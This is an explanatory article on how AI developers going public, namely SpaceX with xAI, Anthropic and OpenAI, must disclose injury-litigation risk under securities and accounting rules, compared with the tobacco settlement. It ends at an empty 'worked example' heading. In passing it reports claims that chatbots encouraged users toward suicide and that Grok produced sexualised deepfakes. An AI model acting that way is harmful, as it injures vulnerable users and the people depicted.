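# Litigation risk in the stock-market filings of AI developers, and what the tobacco settlement suggests about their liability

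## Public offerings, injury claims and the firms involved

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose to buyers in writing the lawsuits that could cost it serious money. Two large American developers of artificial intelligence did this for the first time in 2026. They were SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the chatbot maker xAI, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has started the process but has not yet published its filing. People who believe that chatbots harmed them or their relatives have begun to sue, and little is known about what such claims cost. One possible precedent is the cigarette makers, which faced injury suits for decades and eventually signed the largest civil settlement in American history.

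### How a company goes public

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Before then, the shares belong to founders, employees and private investors such as venture funds. To sell shares to the public, the company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. Most American companies use Form S-1, which contains the prospectus, a document often hundreds of pages long that covers the company's business, accounts, risks and important lawsuits.

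A company going public usually starts by sending the SEC a draft S-1 confidentially, and the agency's staff reply with comments until they have no more. In its notice of this step, Anthropic said little more than that it had submitted a draft, had not yet set a price or number of shares, and would have the option to go public once the SEC finished its review. The notice cites Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering in limited detail without it counting as an offer to sell.

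The company must make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts its "roadshow", the meetings where it pitches the shares to investors. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. From that day anyone, including opposing lawyers, could read its account of the lawsuits against it.

Anthropic set its share price on November 18, and the SEC declared the registration effective the same day. Trading began on the Nasdaq on November 19, and the sale closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). "Effective" means only that the company may sell its shares. SEC staff check whether a prospectus covers what the rules require, but they don't judge whether the shares are worth buying or vouch for the facts. Once public, a company must report every quarter and every year, so it has to update its account of its lawsuits regularly.

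A private company has no duty to tell the public about the lawsuits against it. It may not lie to the people who buy its shares, and a fund about to invest billions will normally ask for and receive a list of lawsuits, but that list isn't made public. Outsiders can still find the cases themselves, since most American court files are open to anyone. They can't easily find threatened claims that haven't been filed, government inquiries, disputes in private arbitration, or the company's own view of how much it could lose. An S-1 discloses some of this, and how much depends on the securities and accounting rules.

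SpaceX and xAI were both private companies in February 2026, when Elon Musk announced on SpaceX's website that xAI would become part of SpaceX through a merger. Fortune (2026) reported that the statement never mentioned Grok, xAI's main product, although some countries had recently blocked the chatbot for producing sexualised deepfakes of women. A private company could leave that out of a merger announcement. Four months later, SpaceX was selling shares to the public and had to disclose any legal trouble at xAI big enough to matter to buyers.

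### Where the three developers stand

The February deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). On June 11 SpaceX sold about 555.6 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion in what was then the largest IPO ever. That price valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable. SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at about $161, which raised the valuation to $2.1 trillion. Each share is a stake in rockets, satellite internet and Grok together, but its buyer has little say over any of them because Musk kept 82.4% of the votes.

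Other reports put the SpaceX total at $85.7 billion, and both numbers are right. The higher one includes shares sold under the "greenshoe", an option that the banks running an IPO normally hold to buy extra shares from the company at the offer price in the following weeks. The banks used it in full, and Saini reported the new total for Reuters on June 15 in *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe*. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives the same figure, but it also gives a count of 638.9 million shares, which at $135 each comes to about $86.2 billion. The release doesn't explain the difference.

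Anthropic broke the record in November, when its first sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. The offer price of $83 a share was above the range the company had told investors to expect. It valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, up from the $965 billion at which private investors had valued it in May, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened the next morning at $111.50, which put the company on course for a $2 trillion valuation, Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported. They closed only 17% above the offer price that day and fell again before the market opened the following day, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Anthropic*.

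The greenshoe lifted Anthropic's total to $93.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock, and Anthropic received the other $91.6 billion. It also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately, on the same terms, to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA. Anthropic therefore raised about $117.6 billion before fees. That figure is more useful for assessing lawsuits than the $1.5 trillion valuation, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares and can't be used directly to pay a court award. A company can pay with cash or by selling more shares, but investors may not want those shares after it has just lost a big case.

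OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft IPO filing, explaining that it expected the news to leak anyway. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* quotes the company as saying that a listing might take a while because there were unspecified "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". CBS News put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes him calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" given "everything happening with safety". Days earlier, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI developers were moving irresponsibly fast.

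Money may also have played a part. By late October OpenAI had cut the valuation it was seeking in a private funding round to $1.25 trillion, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, described the round as a bridge to an IPO. On December 1 EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that investors had shown less interest than the company hoped and that it now wanted no more than $20 billion, down from $30 billion. It also says OpenAI expects to list in the first half of 2027, but doesn't name a source for this. The best on-the-record statement is less specific and comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said on stage on December 8 that 2027 was the most likely time (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*). A 2027 listing is therefore the company's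 stated expectation, and the first half of the year is a plausible guess.

Brockman also said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and that 330 million use it for health questions. With that many users, there are many chances for something to go wrong, and OpenAI has not yet published the stock-market filing in which it would have to describe the legal risk.

### What an injured person has to prove

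Injury law in the United States is mostly state law, but product liability claims are similar in nearly every state. A family might bring one against an AI developer, for example, if they believe that months of conversation with its chatbot drove a relative to suicide. The plaintiff (the person who sues) has to show a defect or a missing warning, causation, and damages, and normally has to show that each is more likely than not.

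The family would start with a product liability claim. Because users of a chatbot mostly get the same model, the family would challenge its design or the lack of a warning, rather than claim that a single unit was faulty. Many states call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable danger at an acceptable cost. Here the alternative might be a version that ends the conversation and offers a crisis line when a user talks about suicide. Some states instead consider whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. On the warning, the family would argue that the developer knew or should have known of the danger and failed to disclose it. Product liability covers only products, however, and courts have disagreed about whether software is one. The family can also sue for negligence, meaning ordinary carelessness, which avoids that question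 but requires them to prove that the developer behaved unreasonably.

Causation is harder to prove. The family must show, usually through scientific experts, that this kind of product can cause this kind of harm, and then that it harmed their relative. If the relative had been depressed for years or had just lost a job, the developer will bring that up, and will also argue that the final act was the relative's own choice. Cigarette makers made the same two arguments for decades, saying that people get lung cancer for other reasons and that smokers choose to smoke.

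If the family gets past that, the jury sets damages for medical bills, lost earnings and, depending on the state, the suffering of the person who died and of the surviving relatives. If the company behaved badly enough, for example by hiding a known danger, the jury can add punitive damages to punish and deter. This is a large part of why plaintiffs' lawyers fight so hard to obtain internal emails and test results.

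Even a $50 million verdict would have little financial effect on a company that has just raised over $100 billion. The larger risk to shareholders depends on how many other people could bring the same claim and whether one win would encourage them to sue.

### When a state sues

A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can also sue a company on behalf of the state or its residents generally. These suits often rely on consumer-protection laws that ban unfair or deceptive business practices. Under many of those laws, the state can win by showing that the company misled people, without proving that any particular person fell ill, which avoids most of the dispute over causation. A state can also sue to recover its own spending, such as the cost of treating sick residents. It is hard for a tobacco company to defend such a suit by arguing that the plaintiff chose to smoke, because the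 plaintiff is the state.

Consumer-protection laws commonly set a civil penalty for each violation. The maximum under California's unfair competition law is $2,500, so a million violations at that rate would come to $2.5 billion. That figure is not a forecast, because judges have wide discretion over penalties and the two sides will argue over whether a violation is one advertisement, one customer or one message. An attorney general can also ask the court to order changes in how the company does business, which may cost it more than the penalty.

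States also have more bargaining power than injured individuals. An injured person usually depends on a lawyer who works for a share of any award and has to pay for experts in the meantime. A rich defendant can outlast that lawyer more easily than it can outlast a state, and states often sue together. A company facing most of them at once has a strong reason to seek a single settlement, which the states are able to offer.

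### The tobacco precedent

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in the 1950s, soon after research tied smoking to lung cancer. For about forty years the companies won or outlasted nearly every case. Juries tended to blame the smoker, and the companies spent so heavily on their defence that many plaintiffs gave up. Then, in the 1990s, internal documents came out showing that the companies had known far more about addiction and disease than they admitted. From 1994 state attorneys general sued to recover what the states had spent on treating sick smokers. In November 1998 the largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states (the other four had already settled). They accepted limits on their advertising and agreed to make yearly payments with no end date, worth roughly $200 billion over the first 25 years.

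Investors may be able to use the past liability of companies that sold a hazardous product to estimate what an AI developer could owe. Like cigarette makers, AI developers sell to a mass market, keep internal records of what their tests find, and can be sued by the same attorneys general. Early wins in court would be little reassurance, because anyone who judged cigarette makers by their court results up to 1990 would have been badly wrong about the following decade.

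There are two reasons to doubt the comparison with tobacco. Smoking causes a known set of diseases at rates that researchers can measure, while the complaints about chatbots range from suicide to deepfakes, and each would need its own proof. The companies also differ in their ability to pay. Cigarette makers were very profitable and could raise prices on addicted customers to cover what they owed, while OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to a report in The Information that Lichtenberg cites.

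## What US securities law requires a company to say about lawsuits

Regulation S-K, an SEC rulebook, determines most of what goes into an S-1 apart from the accounts. Item 103 covers lawsuits in progress, Item 105 covers risks, and Item 303 covers trends that management already knows about. Rule 408, from a separate set of SEC rules, requires a company to add whatever else is needed to keep those statements from misleading people. Investors who bought shares under a false S-1 can sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

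### Lawsuits in progress

Item 103 requires a brief description of every material pending lawsuit except "ordinary routine litigation incidental to the business". The company must name the court, the starting date and the main parties, and describe the alleged facts and what the plaintiff wants, according to the SEC's *Subpart 229.100 — Business*. It must do the same for any case it knows a government authority is contemplating. Item 103 doesn't require this for a private person's threat to sue, and it may not cover a government investigation either. In 2012 a federal judge in New York ruled that Goldman Sachs had no duty under Item 103 to report a Wells notice, the letter in which SEC staff tell a company that they plan to recommend charges.

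A company may leave out a case that is mainly a claim for damages if the amount is no more than 10% of its current assets, meaning cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year. Companies with more current assets can therefore leave out larger claims. If Anthropic held the roughly $117.6 billion from its November share sales in cash and had no other current assets, the threshold in its next report would be about $11.8 billion, far more than one family is likely to win. A company must add together cases that raise largely the same issues, so 1,200 similar suits for $10 million each would exceed that threshold. The total is hard to calculate because plaintiffs often don't name a figure, and California bars them from stating one in a state-court complaint for injury or wrongful death.

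Another exemption covers negligence and similar claims that ordinarily result from the business, unless a claim departs from the normal kind. A car maker, for example, needn't list every lawsuit over a crash. Nobody has settled what is normal for a chatbot maker, and a developer could argue that suicide suits became ordinary once there were enough of them. But more suits would also push the total amount claimed towards the 10% threshold.

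Item 103 is much stricter about pollution. When a government is a party to an environmental case, the company must report it unless it reasonably expects a penalty below $300,000. The SEC raised that figure from $100,000 in 2020, according to National Law Review, and also lets a company choose its own threshold, up to $1 million or 1% of current assets, whichever is lower. Item 103 might therefore require an AI developer to report a modest fine over a data centre's generators but not a billion-dollar injury suit, though other rules may still require the company to mention the suit.

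### Risks, trends and half-truths

Item 105 requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky, and to explain how each one affects the company. Companies mainly use this section to disclose the risk of lawsuits that nobody has filed yet. The SEC extended the requirement from prospectuses to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Paul Atkins, who was a commissioner then and now chairs the agency, expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* (2026), he complained that the result is "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers".

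The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) tried to shorten these sections. It changed the test from the "most significant" risks to "material" ones and told companies to put any generic risks at the end under their own heading. A company whose risk section runs past 15 pages must now add a summary of no more than two pages. But the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (2023) describes a review of 88 companies that had filed annual reports by early February 2021, which found that the sections were getting longer. Many companies put a summary on top of the old text. Anthropic's S-1 has more than 90 pages of risks, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Companies have little reason to cut warnings, since investors rarely sue over unnecessary ones.

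Item 303 requires management, in the section where it explains the company's results, to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, profit or cash. Under SEC guidance from 1989, management first considers whether a known uncertainty, such as a growing number of lawsuits, is reasonably likely to come about. If it concludes that the uncertainty is not, it need not disclose anything. If it can't reach that conclusion, it must assume the uncertainty will come about, and disclose the matter unless a material effect is not reasonably likely. "Reasonably likely" is a lower threshold than "more likely than not", but it excludes remote events.

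Rule 408 can require disclosures that the more specific rules don't. Suppose an S-1 describes three suits over suicides linked to chatbots but omits 400 more that lawyers have threatened to file. Item 103 doesn't cover private threats. But many readers would take the three suits as a fair picture of the problem, and Rule 408 would probably require the company to correct that impression.

### Changes under discussion

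The SEC has not rewritten any of these rules since 2020, though its chair, Atkins, would like to. The agency asked for public comments on Regulation S-K by April 13, 2026, according to Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements*. In his February speech, Atkins suggested moving risks common to most companies into a separate published list. He also suggested protecting companies from lawsuits for failing to mention how they might be affected by widely publicised events that are likely to affect most companies. Atkins offered these as personal ideas, and they would do little for a developer facing claims about its own chatbot.

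Haughey's *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (2026) covers the SEC's proposals as of September 1 and lists none on Items 103, 105 or 303. The agency's agenda includes a broader proposal on "disclosure practices", which Haughey doubts will come before the middle of 2027 (the article prints "2017", an obvious slip). The SEC proposed new disclosure rules on November 13, but they concern executive pay, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that existing requirements remain in force meanwhile.

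Two other proposals could still affect what investors learn about lawsuits. One, from May 5, would let public companies report every six months instead of every quarter, so investors could wait longer for news of a case. The other, from May 19, would keep a company out of the SEC's most demanding category of filer until it had filed reports for 60 months. According to Haughey, even a newly listed company of Anthropic's size would get five years of lighter disclosure rules and would not need an outside auditor's opinion on its financial controls.

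### What counts as material

The Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company told its shareholders before they voted on selling its assets to its largest shareholder. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that disclosing it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test covering anything a shareholder *might* find important, because companies would then bury shareholders in trivia.

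That definition is harder to apply to an event that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who had sold too early sued. The Court applied the *TSC* definition to people buying and selling shares. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its probability against its likely size, in light of everything the company does. A merger can be the biggest event in a small company's history, so talks can be material even when they will probably fail.

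The simplest way to strike that balance is to multiply. The figures here are invented:

| Possible event | Chance | Loss | Chance × loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One injury verdict | 90% | $50 million | $45 million |
| Mass litigation over a chatbot | 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| The same, after damaging internal documents come out | 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion |

The expected loss from the remote catastrophe is about 22 times that from the near-certain verdict, so a company that told investors only about the verdict would have left out the larger risk. A change in the odds can also be news to investors. The documents in the last row of the table add $9 billion to the expected loss before anyone has won a case.

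Multiplying a possible loss by its probability isn't enough to decide whether it is material, however. A certain cost of $1 billion is less than 0.07% of Anthropic's value at the IPO, and many shareholders would ignore it. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion has the same expected value but is worse, because that loss would use up most of the money Anthropic raised in November, just when investors had least reason to supply more. For a company worth $50 billion, the same loss would wipe out the shareholders. And if the chance is 1% every year, it comes to nearly 10% over a decade. SEC staff have warned companies since 1999 not to decide materiality by a percentage alone.

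A remote catastrophe can therefore belong in the risk factors under Item 105 even though Item 303 doesn't require the company to disclose it. The SEC said in its 1989 guidance that *Basic*'s balancing test does not apply to Item 303.

In February 2026, Ervine half-seriously asked in *AI* (2026), a post on a securities-law blog, whether AI developers would warn investors that their products might destroy humanity. The post noted that nobody would be left to sue, but also that silence would look strange when the companies' chief executives had discussed the danger in public. Anthropic later warned of "existential risks to humanity". Smaller disasters matter more for estimating legal liability, because they leave plaintiffs, courts and a company to sue.

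### Who pays for a false prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the shares sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood when it became effective. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers can sue the company, the executives who signed the statement, the directors, the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and experts such as auditors, who are liable only for the parts they certified. Buyers don't have to show that anyone lied or was careless, and they usually don't have to show that they read the document.

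The Supreme Court said in 1983 that the company's own liability is "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". The company can argue that the error was immaterial or that the buyer knew the truth, but showing that it was careful is not a defence. Directors and underwriters do have a "due diligence" defence, which requires them to prove that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. For parts that an expert certified, such as audited accounts, they need only prove that they had no reasonable ground for doubt.

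In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a case about a builder of bowling alleys, the court rejected the due diligence defence for outside directors and underwriters who had accepted management's answers without checking the company's own records. A bank underwriting an AI developer's shares might lose the defence in the same way if its lawyers asked whether there were serious safety complaints but never read the complaint files.

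Damages start from the price the buyer paid, or the offer price if that was lower. Someone who bought Anthropic at its $111.50 opening price and sued while still holding the share, then worth $60, would have lost $51.50 but could recover at most $23, the gap between the $83 offer price and $60. If all 980 million shares in the first sale qualified, the total would be about $22.5 billion. The company can reduce this by proving that part of the fall had another cause, such as a slump in all AI shares. An underwriter's liability is normally limited to the total price of the shares it underwrote.

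An injury case could make a developer liable to its shareholders as well as to the family. If a trial that ended in a $50 million verdict revealed a danger that the company had hidden from investors, and its share price collapsed, the shareholders' claims could, on these figures, be hundreds of times larger than the family's.

Section 12(a)(2) of the same act covers people who sell shares using a false prospectus or false oral statements. A buyer who still has the shares can return them for the purchase price plus interest. Sellers aren't liable if they prove that they didn't know of the falsehood and couldn't have discovered it with reasonable care, so the company has slightly more protection under section 12 than under section 11.

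A buyer suing under section 11 must also trace their shares to the registration statement in question, as the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). The software company Slack had listed on the stock market in 2019 without a conventional IPO, and its registered shares traded alongside others that it didn't have to register. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares and sued, but couldn't show which kind they were. Tracing is easy just after an ordinary IPO, since only registered shares are trading. It gets much harder once employees and early investors start to sell, because brokers hold shares in pools and can't match a buyer to a particular batch. The $26.0 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately will make tracing harder when they reach the market.

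Buyers must also sue under section 11 within a year of when they discovered the falsehood, or should have, and no later than three years after the offering, which for Anthropic's IPO means about November 2029. Smokers sued for about forty years before the cigarette makers' defences failed. If claims against AI developers take even a tenth as long to succeed, it will be too late for people who bought in the IPO to sue under section 11.

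### Warnings about the future

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 includes a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts. A company is not liable to private plaintiffs for such a statement if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the plaintiffs can't prove that the company knew it was false.

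The safe harbour doesn't cover an IPO. The usual explanation is that a company selling shares to the public for the first time has a strong motive to exaggerate and no record of public forecasts for investors to check. The safe harbour can apply to the company's reports once it is public, so it might protect a prediction about lawsuits in Anthropic's first annual report even though it didn't protect the same prediction in the S-1.

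For an IPO, companies must rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution", which protects predictions accompanied by specific warnings. Investors in bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino sued over a prospectus that expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to repay them. In 1993, a federal appeals court dismissed their suit because the prospectus had explained in detail why this particular casino might fail. General warnings that business is uncertain would not have been enough. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises that well-drafted risk factors can serve both this doctrine and the 1995 safe harbour, which helps explain why lawyers write so many of them.

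Neither protection covers a statement about the present or the past. A company that predicts few injury claims may be protected if it explains why the prediction could be wrong, but it can't use those warnings to defend a false statement that it has received no complaints.

### Risks that have already happened

Courts disagree about whether a company misleads investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Its lawyers and policy staff warned that disclosure would bring "immediate regulatory interest". Google's parent, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed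 investors to sue, reasoning that a warning about possible data leaks can mislead if the company knows one has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

Facebook warned investors in its 2016 annual report that improper access to user data could harm its business. It already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained such data, but the scandal that sent its shares down came later. Facebook argued that a risk factor is about the future and doesn't imply that the event has never occurred, and that its business had not yet been harmed. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let the investors' main claims proceed because the improper access itself had already happened. The Supreme Court heard oral argument in Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

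Other federal appeals courts have been more favorable to companies. In an unpublished 2015 decision about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors are about the future and that investors wouldn't read them as descriptions of the present. The First Circuit has asked whether the company knew that the harm was nearly certain. The companies' strongest argument is that if every "could" implies "never has", careful lawyers will lengthen every warning with old incidents. But an investor reading that a chatbot could contribute to a suicide would surely want to know if the developer already had reports of several such suicides.

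The Ninth Circuit's approach matters most here because Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco. Those decisions were about periodic reports, where investors who sue must also prove intent or recklessness. The same wording could be riskier in an S-1 because section 11 requires neither. A developer can avoid the dispute by disclosing the past incident, but this gives injury lawyers a statement to quote.

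### Opinions and silence

Some securities lawyers now suggest opening the risk section with a sentence describing its contents as beliefs and opinions about the future. Companies often describe lawsuits the same way, stating that they "believe" the claims have no merit. How much this wording helps depends on *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and investors sued under section 11.

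The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed that opinion, and those facts would surprise a reasonable investor. The Court's examples include a company that calls its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the federal government disagrees. A company doesn't have to reveal every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's disagreement. By the same logic, an AI developer may write that it believes a claim over a suicide is baseless, but it risks misleading investors if its own investigators have concluded that its chatbot probably contributed to the suicide.

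The consequences of writing nothing depend on the document. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a company that stored heavy fuel oil for customers had not discussed an international rule that would sharply cut demand for the oil. Investors sued under Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, arguing that Item 303 required the disclosure. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a "pure omission" doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, though a half-truth does. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he says to his parents that he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he doesn't mention dessert.

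Section 11, by contrast, expressly covers material facts that a company was required to include but omitted. If a developer violates Item 303 by failing to disclose in its S-1 that many lawsuits are likely, buyers can sue over the omission itself. If the omission is in a later annual report, investors suing under Rule 10b-5(b) must identify a statement that it made misleading, though the SEC can still take action.

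### Arbitration in place of class actions

A small shareholder has little to gain from suing alone. Someone who bought 100 shares at Anthropic's offer price and could claim $23 on each would be owed $2,300, less than a securities lawyer charges for a few hours' work. Class actions solve this by combining many small claims in one suit. For years the SEC stopped companies from avoiding class actions through mandatory arbitration, which sends disputes to a private tribunal. It did so informally, by refusing to let IPOs with arbitration clauses go ahead. The investment firm Carlyle dropped its clause in 2012 for that reason.

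In September 2025 the SEC voted three to one to end the practice, concluding from Supreme Court decisions that mandatory arbitration clauses are consistent with federal securities law. It left courts to decide whether the clauses are enforceable. State law can still prohibit them, and Atkins noted that Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, had banned mandatory arbitration of federal securities claims that summer.

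SpaceX, a Texas corporation, became the first major company to use the new policy in an IPO. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that the company's bylaws send every shareholder dispute first to the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024. Only federal courts can hear fraud claims under the Securities Exchange Act, including Rule 10b-5 claims, so the Business Court must reject them, and they then go to arbitration. Claims over the IPO prospectus, including those under section 11, stay in the Business Court, although Fortune (2026) reported that all shareholder claims would have to go to binding arbitration.

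The bylaws ban class actions in both places. They also protect the underwriters, whom investors usually sue along with the company. If investors bring more than three similar claims within three years, all but the first have to wait. The first result indicates what the others are worth but doesn't bind them, so SpaceX gives up the main benefit of a class settlement for a defendant, which is that it ends the whole dispute. According to Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*, SpaceX kept the right to seek to combine claims itself.

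A shareholder can still bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. But the bylaws require owning at least 3% of the stock to do so, a stake worth about $53 billion at the IPO price.

Courts have not yet decided whether these provisions are valid. Manesh thinks the class-action ban is strongest in arbitration, where federal arbitration law supports it, and less certain for IPO claims in the Business Court, because the Securities Act doesn't let companies make investors waive its protections. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) notes that there is very little case law on class-action bans that apply outside arbitration, and questions whether someone who buys shares on an exchange has agreed to the bylaws. If courts uphold the ban, SpaceX faces much less risk from small investors who think it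 hid legal trouble at xAI. Large funds could still afford to sue alone, and people who claim that Grok harmed them could also sue, since the bylaws cover only disputes with shareholders.

Anthropic went public as a Delaware corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It could therefore impose a similar arbitration requirement only if a court found that federal arbitration law overrides Delaware's ban. OpenAI has not yet published its choice. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026) reported in June that some shareholder advocates want both companies to stay in Delaware. One of them, Kyle Seeley of New York State's public pension fund, said that avoiding Texas would resolve many of the concerns about the two offerings.

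## When a lawsuit must be recorded as a loss

Securities law governs what a company writes about its lawsuits, but whether a lawsuit reduces the company's reported profit depends on an accounting standard, ASC 450-20. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes accounting rules for American companies, issued the core of the standard in 1975 as Statement No. 5, and the main tests have not changed.

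The standard covers loss contingencies, which are existing situations that may cost the company money, depending on a later event such as a verdict. A company applies it to the accounts in its S-1 and to all the accounts it publishes afterwards.

### Probable, reasonably possible and remote

Management first judges how likely the loss is. The PCAOB, the US regulator of auditors, reprints the definitions from the 1975 text in *AU Section 337B*. A loss is probable if the event that would confirm it is "likely to occur", remote if the chance is "slight", and reasonably possible if the chance is in between. Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* notes that the standard attaches no percentages to these words. By convention, many accountants treat "probable" as roughly 70% or more, but two careful companies could classify the same lawsuit differently.

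KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments, guarantees* lists three possible results: the company records a loss and discloses it, discloses it without recording it, or does neither.

Recording a loss, which accountants call accruing it, means subtracting it from profit now even if the payment is years away. A company must do this if it had probably incurred a liability by the closing date of the accounts and can reasonably estimate the amount. An accrual doesn't set any cash aside, so a company that has accrued $1 billion for lawsuits may not have $1 billion available to pay plaintiffs.

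A company records a probable loss from a lawsuit in a given year's accounts only if the event behind the claim happened before that year ended. Suppose a developer's financial year ends on December 31 and it publishes its accounts in late February. If a user died in November and the family sues in January, any probable loss belongs to the old year. If the user died in January, the loss belongs to the new year, though the company may still have to mention it in the old year's accounts.

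A new lawsuit doesn't automatically lead to an accrual. Management considers its lawyers' views, the progress of the case, how the company and others have fared in similar cases, and whether it intends to fight or settle. A company that plans to fight every case can more easily argue that a loss isn't probable, even when the facts are against it.

### Why companies record the low end

A company can rarely put a single obvious figure on its loss from a lawsuit. In 1976 the FASB issued an interpretation, mentioned in Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies*, for losses estimated as a range. If one figure in the range is a better estimate than the others, the company accrues that figure. Otherwise it accrues the lowest, because it will probably lose at least that much but can't say the same of any higher amount.

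Recording the low end of the range tends to understate the loss. If every amount between $200 million and $600 million is equally likely, the average outcome is $400 million, but the company records only $200 million.

An offer to settle usually sets the low end of the range of estimated losses. In an example in PwC's *US GAAP*, a company accrues $15 million, the bottom of its range, because no other figure in the range is a better estimate. Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees* warns that a company will find it extremely difficult to avoid accruing the amount it offered, even if it withdraws the offer before publishing its accounts. A company's lawyers therefore have to consider how an offer would affect its reported profit before they make one.

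### Further losses and claims nobody has filed

If a loss beyond the accrued amount is at least reasonably possible, the company must describe it in the notes, which are the audited explanations that accompany the accounts. It must either estimate the possible further loss or state that it can't. Companies facing serious litigation have good reasons to say they can't make an estimate.

A separate test applies to claims that nobody has made yet. If the potential claimant has shown no sign of knowing about the claim, the company has to disclose it only if someone will probably bring it and there is a reasonable possibility that the company will lose. The 1975 text gives the example of an accident or other catastrophe, after which people predictably seek compensation, so the company may have to treat their claims as probable before anyone makes them. In the text's other example, a company suspects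 it has infringed a patent but the owner hasn't noticed, so it may not have to disclose the possible claim.

For an AI developer, a widely reported chatbot failure that injured many people would resemble the accident. If the developer has logs in which its chatbot appears to encourage a suicide, but the family has never seen the conversation, the case is more like the patent. Accounting rules might then not require the developer to record or disclose a loss, although the securities rules on misleading statements could still require disclosure.

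Much of the evidence for these judgments comes from a company's lawyers, who are reluctant to provide it when auditors write to ask about its cases. Under a policy that the American Bar Association adopted in 1975, lawyers normally call an outcome probable or remote only in clear cases, and estimate a loss only if the estimate is very unlikely to be wrong. Few cases qualify, because juries are hard to predict. Lawyers also fear that sharing a frank assessment with auditors would weaken its legal confidentiality, allowing plaintiffs to obtain it and use it as an admission.

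Under the 1975 text, a lawyer's failure to predict a win doesn't make a loss probable. So when lawyers won't predict the outcome, companies tend to classify the case as "reasonably possible" and give no figure.

### A worked example

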